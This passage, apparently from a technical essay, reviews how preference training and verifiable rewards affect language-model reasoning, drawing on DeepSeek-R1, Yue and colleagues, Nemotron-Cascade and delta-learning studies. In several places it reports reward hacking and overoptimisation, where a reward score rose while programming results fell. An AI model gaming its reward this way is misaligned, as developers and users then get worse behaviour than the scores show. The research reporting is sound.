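| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 75.9 | 68.9 |
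| IFEval (instructions a program can verify) | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| ArenaHard (preference) | 85.5 | 53.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference) | 70.0 | 24.7 |

R1-Zero solved far more of the hard problems than DeepSeek-V3, but judges liked its answers far less. Its text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument. InstructGPT's answers had become more popular without better benchmark scores, and R1-Zero shows that the reverse can happen. DeepSeek-V3 had already been through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. DeepSeek later added a preference stage to make the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, more pleasant to use.

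### What else had changed

R1-Zero differs from models such as InstructGPT in much more than the reward, so its 62-point rise on AIME can't all be credited to rewarding correct answers.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on customers' requests, most of them for some kind of writing. DeepSeek's prompts for reasoning instead included 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

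The answers were much longer than InstructGPT's example answers, which averaged fewer than 100 tokens. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536, and its score jumped when the researchers raised the limit. Preference training also lengthened answers in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, but there the reward model gave higher scores for length itself. R1-Zero received a higher reward for a longer answer only if the extra working led to a correct result.

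Generating more text does not explain the gain by itself. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems with one attempt per problem, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised that only to 13.4%. Guo and colleagues argue that separate attempts can't build on one another, whereas a reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back.

R1-Zero's training was much larger than InstructGPT's in absolute terms. It ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, while InstructGPT's policy wrote roughly 250,000. It was still small as a share of the original training. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, R1-Zero would have written about 1.4% as many tokens as the 14.8 trillion in its base model's training data. Each token took more computation than in the original training, because the policy had to write it first, but most answers were far shorter than the limit.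 OpenAI had partly attributed InstructGPT's lack of new abilities to the small share of computing power it used. R1-Zero's share was probably similar, so a small share alone can't explain why preference training didn't improve problem-solving.

Finally, the base model was far stronger. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them used for each token, and was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Its training data also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned some of their reasoning indirectly. It could solve some AIME problems before the reinforcement learning began, so there were correct answers to reinforce.

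The smaller experiments are better evidence about the reward itself because they held more of these things constant. R1-Zero shows how large the gain can be when a checked reward is combined with suitable problems, long answers and a strong base model.

### Can the base model already do it?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether verifiable rewards teach a model anything new. They compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards by counting how many problems each could solve in up to 1,024 attempts. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

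The trained models were clearly better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's when both had 128 attempts.

The researchers also followed a 7-billion-parameter model during training on 2,000 olympiad-style problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives the model's scores on other Omni-MATH problems and on 500 problems from MATH.

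| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training can raise the score for a single attempt and lower the score for 256 attempts because it concentrates probability. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training on other problems lowers that 1% to 0.1%, the chance falls to 23%, while the single-attempt score hardly changes. After the same training, the model may nearly always solve a problem that it used to solve in 20% of its attempts, which raises the single-attempt score.

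Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these from GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

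The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues write in their summary that base models score higher when the number of attempts is large, but their detailed results include exceptions. After 150 steps, the trained model was a point ahead of the base model on MATH with 256 attempts. They also trained the model with six different algorithms, and three of the resulting models beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems with 256 attempts. These three leads are weak evidence of new ability, because the largest was 0.6 points, or about five problems. The decline is also small until late in training.

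The researchers did extend what a model could solve with one method, training it on a stronger model's solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

This objection is about whether the training creates new abilities, and much less about whether it is useful. A user who asks once benefits when the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 28%, and usually has no answer key for picking the best of 256 attempts. Preference training would face the same limit, and it favours correct answers only as far as the judges can recognise them.

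### Douglas's reply

When Patel raised this research in the May 2025 interview, Douglas doubted that the experiments had used nearly as much computation for reinforcement learning as for training the base models. He pointed to DeepMind's programs for Go and chess, which learned to play better than any human from the reward alone. In his view, nothing in the algorithm prevents a language model from gaining new knowledge in the same way, given a clean enough reward and enough computation.

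The sizes of the experiments support his doubt. The 450 steps in the table involved about 460,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, less than a tenth of the number that R1-Zero, a far larger model, produced in training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could eventually take a model beyond its base, and name continued scaling as one way forward. But in their experiment, more training lowered the score for 256 attempts, even on the training problems. That run went over the same 2,000 problems almost 30 times, so the decline may be due to too few problems rather than too much reinforcement learning.

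Douglas himself mentioned a weakness in the comparison with Go. Every game has a winner, so the program always gets a signal, while a language model has to succeed at a task at least some of the time before it can learn from it. Yue and colleagues add that a language model has far more possible outputs than a Go player has moves. The model relies on its original training to find sensible outputs, which makes it unlikely to try anything very different.

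In the same conversation, Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, argued that it matters a great deal that training focuses a model on reasonable actions, because even monkeys typing at random would eventually produce Shakespeare. On this view, reliability is a large part of what people mean by ability.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues. A curriculum orders the training problems, typically from easier to harder. In principle, this could help a model with problems it never solves, because skills learned on easier ones might lead to a first correct answer, which GRPO could then reinforce.

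Yue and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a model acts over many turns and learns from the results instead of submitting a single answer for grading. Karpathy came to a similar view. The Decoder reports that he later became pessimistic about reinforcement learning for language models and hoped for training environments where models could make decisions and see how well those decisions worked. According to the report, the main difficulty is building enough varied, high-quality environments.

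## 2025 and 2026: preference training inside reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved hard problems, but people found its writing difficult to read, so DeepSeek brought preference training back for the finished model, DeepSeek-R1. Other developers have also kept preference training as one of several training stages. Some of them publish test scores after each stage, which show its effect on problem-solving in more detail than the InstructGPT or GPT-4 reports did.

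### Four hundred steps in DeepSeek-R1

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for three intermediate checkpoints of the model. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, which produced Dev1. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers turned Dev1 into Dev2. Dev3 came from another round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems with solutions that had passed a check. A last round of reinforcement learning, which combined rewards for correct answers with rewards for pleasing ones, produced DeepSeek-R1.

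DeepSeek used its ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, instead of people to compare answers for the preference reward. The assistant judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. The company also balanced the lengths of winners and losers to keep the reward model from learning to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs, all on questions that don't call for mathematical or technical reasoning. During training, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final reply, not the reasoning before it.

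The last round lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the final 400, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. An appendix shows a run in which the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. Gao and colleagues had seen quality fall this way on the kind of prompt the reward model was judging. DeepSeek's run shows that training on a flawed reward for chat can also make a model worse at programming, a subject the 66,000 pairs did not cover.

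| Test | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preference) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
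| Codeforces (rating) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

Training with rewards for correct answers, the step between Dev1 and Dev2, raised the AIME score by 15 points and lowered the ArenaHard score by about four. The last round added 17 points on ArenaHard and 25 on AlpacaEval 2, but less than two on each of the mathematics, science and LiveCodeBench tests, including 1.7 points on AIME, which is equivalent to half a problem.

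The exception is the Codeforces rating, which rose 283 points. The preference reward probably didn't cause the rise, because the model was also rewarded for programs that passed their tests, and too much preference reward had lowered Codeforces results. Results from a checkpoint at step 1,300, just before the preference reward was added, would separate the two effects.

The chat gains also call for some caution because DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the reward model learned to predict the sort of verdict that ArenaHard measures. Human votes on Chatbot Arena provide independent evidence. DeepSeek-R1 shared first place there in late January 2025, after the site's correction for style, but there are no such votes for Dev3 to allow a comparison.

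Another part of DeepSeek's training process had a small alignment tax. To stop the model from switching languages partway through its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent and left math performance unchanged, but slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek used it anyway because people find the result easier to read.

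### When preference training comes last

The Korean company NAVER Cloud used a similar order of stages. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then verifiable rewards, then a stage to keep its reasoning within a given length, and finally preference training. During preference training, the model lost a little of the reasoning ability it had just gained. The report gives no figures for the loss, but it cites Alibaba's Qwen3 report as having found a similar pattern. Expert raters labelled some of NAVER's preference pairs, and the company's own judge models labelled the others.

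The KL penalty, rather than the preferences themselves, may have caused the loss in reasoning. NAVER had dropped the penalty while training on verifiable rewards, so that the model could explore, and restored it at a fairly strong 0.1 for preference training. The report describes this penalty as keeping the model close to the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. If that means the checkpoint from before the verifiable rewards, the penalty was pulling the model back towards a version that reasoned less well, and the model would have lost some reasoning ability even with a perfect reward model.

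NAVER addressed this by training on both rewards at once, with problems of both kinds in every batch. According to the report, this preserved the gains from each. The mathematics problems in each batch counteract any update that would raise the reward model's score but worsen performance in mathematics. DeepSeek's last round also combined the two rewards, which may be why 400 steps with the preference reward did no visible harm.

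### When it comes first

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence against a simple reading of Douglas's claim. The Nvidia researchers started from Qwen3 base models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters and first trained them to imitate long answers, many of them written by a later version of DeepSeek-R1. They then did preference training before any other reinforcement learning. Separate stages followed for following exact instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and repairing software, each with its own reward.

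The reward model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on 82,000 pairs. About 46,000 came from two public collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which Wang and colleagues describe as human preference data. They generated the rest without a judge. For each pair, a strong model answered a slightly altered, off-topic version of the prompt, and a weaker model answered the original. The strong model's fluent but off-topic answer was labeled the worse of the two, which trains a reward model not to favor an answer just because it is polished.

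They removed all prompts about mathematics and competitive programming from the preference stage. The table shows scores before and after that stage for the two models that always reason before they answer. AIME scores are averages over 64 attempts at each problem.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (preference) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
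| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 38.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can verify) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

A third model, with 8 billion parameters and reasoning that can be turned off, changed by similar amounts. The rise in programming scores is far too large to be chance, but the 14-billion-parameter model's 0.7-point change on AIME 2025 could easily be chance, since it amounts to about 13 of that model's 1,920 attempts.

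These gains also make up a large part of the total improvement from reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 14.7 points on LiveCodeBench v6 over all the reinforcement learning stages, 10.6 of them from the preference stage. On AIME 2025, the preference stage supplied 3.5 of the 9.8 points gained. As with DPO in Tülu 3, preference training came first, when the easy improvements were still available. But Wang and colleagues had earlier tried the reverse order and found that mathematics training started from a better position and needed far fewer steps when it followed the preference stage.

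The exception is IFEval, where the smaller model lost 21 points. Wang and colleagues think the reward model gives higher scores to responses with qualities people like, even when these conflict with the exact wording of an instruction. The next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying instructions that a program can check, raised the IFEval score from 45.5 to 83.3.

### Did more answers simply finish?

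The model improved at programming contests even though the preference training prompts included no contest problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to less repetition and rambling after the preference stage, which let more solutions fit within the tests' 64,000-token limit. An answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was good.

The training setup makes this plausible. The preference stage limited answers to 12,000 tokens. The reward model normally scored only the final reply, but if the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit, the reward model scored the unfinished working instead. It had not been trained on such text and usually gave it a low score, so this stage penalized long-windedness whether or not any rater had objected to it. Overlong answers were common after supervised fine-tuning, when small and medium-sized models typically left 15–20%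 of their AIME answers unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. If a share x of answers used to hit the length limit but now finish, and a fraction a of those are right, the score rises by x · a. The value of a is probably low, because the problems that take longest tend to be hard. If a is 30%, this would explain the smaller model's 3.5-point gain on AIME 2025 as long as about 12% of its answers used to hit the limit, which is believable.

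Truncation would have to be more common to explain the gain in programming. Even if the programs that were no longer cut off were right 67% of the time, the model's average after the stage, 16% of all answers must have been cut off at 64,000 tokens to produce a gain of 10.6 points. If those programs were right 40% of the time, the figure rises to 27%. These rates are at least as high as the rate for AIME at half the limit. They are still possible, because a model stuck in a loop will exceed any limit.

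In the same paper, the preference stage sharply shortened the reasoning of the 8-billion-parameter model with the switch on LiveCodeBench, and accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems. The next stage shortened the reasoning by another 20%, but accuracy fell by half a point. Shorter reasoning therefore did not improve accuracy by itself. This would be expected if the earlier gain came from the model finishing more of its answers, and most answers were already finishing by the next stage.

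In a separate experiment on an older 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the reward model from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, which changed programming scores by no more than 1%. If the gain in programming depended on how well the reward model tells good answers from bad ones, a model ten times as large should have changed the scores more. A length limit that is the same in every run fits this result better. In mathematics, though, the AIME 2025 score was about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest. The policy in this experiment had already trained on verifiable rewards for both subjects.

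The model with the switch did best on AIME and LiveCodeBench when half of its preference training took place with reasoning turned off, although both tests were run with it on. If the only benefit were learning to finish reasoning within the length limit, training entirely with reasoning on should have worked at least as well. Something else also carried over, perhaps a general habit of sticking to the question.

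The cleanest test would be to count the unfinished answers before and after the stage and compare accuracy on the rest. Whichever explanation is right, the gain doesn't seem to come from raters recognising correct solutions. Wang and colleagues had expected the reward model to be less reliable on mathematics than a program that checks the answer, and when they left the mathematics prompts in, performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2%. Preference training improved mathematics when the training prompts excluded it, which is close to what Bai and colleagues found with coding in 2022.

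Douglas's claim applies only loosely to this case, because the method that improved performance hardly involved people's judgement of solutions. A developer who took the claim to mean that preference training is useless for problem-solving would have missed most of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain in programming.

### Using the two rewards together

Nvidia's preference stage ran for about 800 steps without a KL penalty, twice as long as DeepSeek was willing to use its preference reward. The size of Nvidia's reward model, 72 billion parameters, seems to have made this possible. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, an early version of the training stayed stable for only 350 steps, and reaching 950 required a KL penalty and other precautions. The smaller model also made the policy's outputs longer, while the larger one kept their length steady. Even so, Wang and colleagues used only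 prompts from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar ones could make training collapse.

They found that a checked reward can go wrong too. A program that verifies a request for a summary of under 300 words gives full marks to a terrible summary of 200. When they trained on that check alone, ArenaHard scores fell. For the models that always reason, they combined the check with the reward model:

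reward = 1 + σ(s) if the answer passes the check, and 0 if it fails

Here s is the reward model's score for the answer, measured in standard deviations above or below the average for the same prompt. An answer that passes earns 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below. An answer that fails earns nothing, whatever its score, so preferences only rank the answers that pass. ArenaHard still fell by about three points in this stage, but the loss was much smaller than the gain in instruction following.

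### Pairs that nobody judged

Tülu 3's gains from DPO may have depended on GPT-4o recognising correct answers when it labelled the pairs. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment without a judge, using the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and the same 271,000 prompts. Model size alone determined the labels, as every winning answer came from a 3-billion-parameter model and every losing one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family.

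The result matched Tülu 3 on average across 11 benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, without using answers from any model stronger than the one being trained. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation, and leaving out GPT-4o saved roughly $10,000.

A model can improve by training on pairs of answers from two weaker models. Suppose the model in training checks its working 60% of the time, the 3-billion-parameter model 40% and the smaller one 20%. Imitating the winning answers would lower the model's rate towards 40%. A pairwise loss instead makes checking more likely, whatever the model's starting rate, because checking appears more often in winners than in losers. Geng and colleagues call the difference between the two answers the delta. They also prove, for a much simpler kind of model, that the difference between two poor teachers can point in the right direction even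 when each teacher alone would mislead.

Their clearest demonstration involves no problem-solving. Llama 3.2 3B put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in each answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The experiment also illustrates why overoptimisation happens so easily. A preference for three headings over two gives the model a direction but doesn't specify where to stop.

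The effects were much smaller on real benchmarks than in the controlled tests. The table shows average scores for Llama 3.1 8B over eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. The model's starting average was 63.9.

| Data | Imitating the winners | DPO on the pairs | DPO on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI-labelled pairs from weaker models | 56.1 | 64.5 | not tested |
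| Its own answers over those of a 3B model | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

A gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence, and the same model's improvement on the coding benchmark is about one problem out of 164. The pattern of results is more convincing than the size of the gains, because imitation hurt in both cases and reversing the pairs turned a gain into a loss. Geng and colleagues conclude that the winning answers need not be better than what the model can already write, as long as they are not much worse. Beyond that, the gap between winner and loser matters most.

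This result fits Douglas's diagnosis but not his proposed remedy. Model size is a crude label, but confident prose and flattery can't change it. Larger models give better answers on average, and errors in individual pairs tend to cancel out over hundreds of thousands of pairs, unlike a crowd worker's taste for long answers. But Douglas proposed a more accurate signal of whether the model had got the answer right, and these pairs don't check for that.

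### Preferring wrong answers to right ones

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the idea on a model that already reasons at length, the 8-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron. They trained it on mathematics problems, mainly with DPO. Pairs of unchecked solutions from two weak models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, worked about as well as pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution from DeepSeek-R1. Imitation again depended on the quality of the examples, improving the model when they came from DeepSeek-R1 and making it worse when they came from the 7-billion-parameter model.

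Lee and colleagues then kept the weakest model's answers as the losers and took the winners from better and better models. Scores in mathematics hardly moved, but scores in science and programming rose steadily, even though no training problem came from either subject. They suspect that the trained model was already so good at school and competition mathematics that it had little left to gain. A language model also rated the answers from one to five on several qualities, including how well each step followed from the last. On that quality, the winners' lead over the losers grew from about one point to two as the model supplying the winners improved.

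One experiment tested whether the preferred solution needs to be correct. The researchers took 3,500 problems and a single model's solutions to them, and built four sets of pairs. The first set followed the usual practice of preferring a correct solution to an incorrect one. The second preferred the incorrect solution, the third paired two correct solutions, and the fourth paired two incorrect ones. The starting model averaged about 71.1% in mathematics, and training on each set raised its average to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual arrangement helped most, but training the model to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones helped more than training it on pairs in which both were incorrect.

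Lee and colleagues infer that much of what a model learns from a pair comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. They may be right, but this experiment is weak support. A correct solution usually has better reasoning too, so reversing the pairs should have taught worse reasoning and lowered the score, as it did for Geng and colleagues. If the score rises whichever solution is marked as preferred, part of the gain comes from something the four sets share, such as a little more training on this kind of text, or from chance, since the whole range is only 1.1 points wide.

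Their experiment with selected pairs supports the inference better. Taking one quality at a time, they chose from 16,500 pairs those in which the winner led by the widest margin. Training on 1,000 of these raised scores on hard mathematics by up to 2.3 points, and training on 5,000 worked about as well as training on the full set. Choosing pairs by how well the steps followed from one another worked most consistently.

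Pang and colleagues had raised a model's GSM8K score by 26 points, from 56%, using pairs with a correct winner, so correctness can matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained extensively in reasoning. For a model like that, which answer wins seems to matter much less, but there is also much less room for any pair to improve it.

### Judges that reason first

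Rewards for correct answers don't cover essays, advice or most of what people ask assistants to do. DeepSeek describes scaling up reinforcement learning for such tasks as an open problem. Preference training already shapes reasoning on them indirectly. DeepSeek, NAVER and Nvidia all use the helpfulness reward model to score only the final reply, but the update makes the whole output more or less likely, including the hidden reasoning. The reward therefore doesn't restrict how the policy reasons, provided it produces a reply people would like.

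A more ambitious approach is to have the judge reason as well. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, train a language model to write down its thoughts about an answer before scoring it. The score is the probability that the model would then reply "Yes" to a question such as whether the answer is good. Since different thoughts lead to different scores, they average over them:

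P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

where p_A is the average probability of "Yes" for answer A. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the logarithm of p as the score.

For example, the judge might write two sets of thoughts about the answer that a person preferred, leading to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and two about the other answer, leading to 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, so the judge gives the person's choice a 70% chance. Training then makes the thoughts that led to 0.9 more likely and those that led to 0.4 less likely. It also multiplies the whole update by 0.3, the chance that the judge gave to the wrong outcome. If the judge had already given the person's choice a 95% chance, the multiplier would be only 0.05.

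Earlier methods treated a person's choice like the correct answer to a maths problem, giving the judge a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. They weighted every pair equally. When Feng and colleagues removed the weighting from their own method, accuracy on pairs of maths solutions fell from 81.6% to 62.1%, so the weighting accounts for much of the improvement.

Compared with a standard reward model built on the same 3-billion-parameter language model, the reasoning judge predicted the winner more often on all three kinds of pairs they tested:

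| Pairs | Standard reward model | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Following complex instructions | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Maths solutions | 77.2% | 81.6% |

These figures measure only how well the judge predicts choices. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model with the highest benchmark score did not necessarily produce the best assistant.

Reasoning also helped most in mathematics, where a program could often have checked the answer. It added only 1.3 points on pairs testing helpfulness and harmlessness, where developers most need a judge because there is no answer key. Those pairs come from Bai and colleagues' 2022 data, and the researchers often disagreed with the crowd workers who labeled them. Training rewards a judge for predicting the crowd worker's choice, however carefully the judge reasons about the pair.
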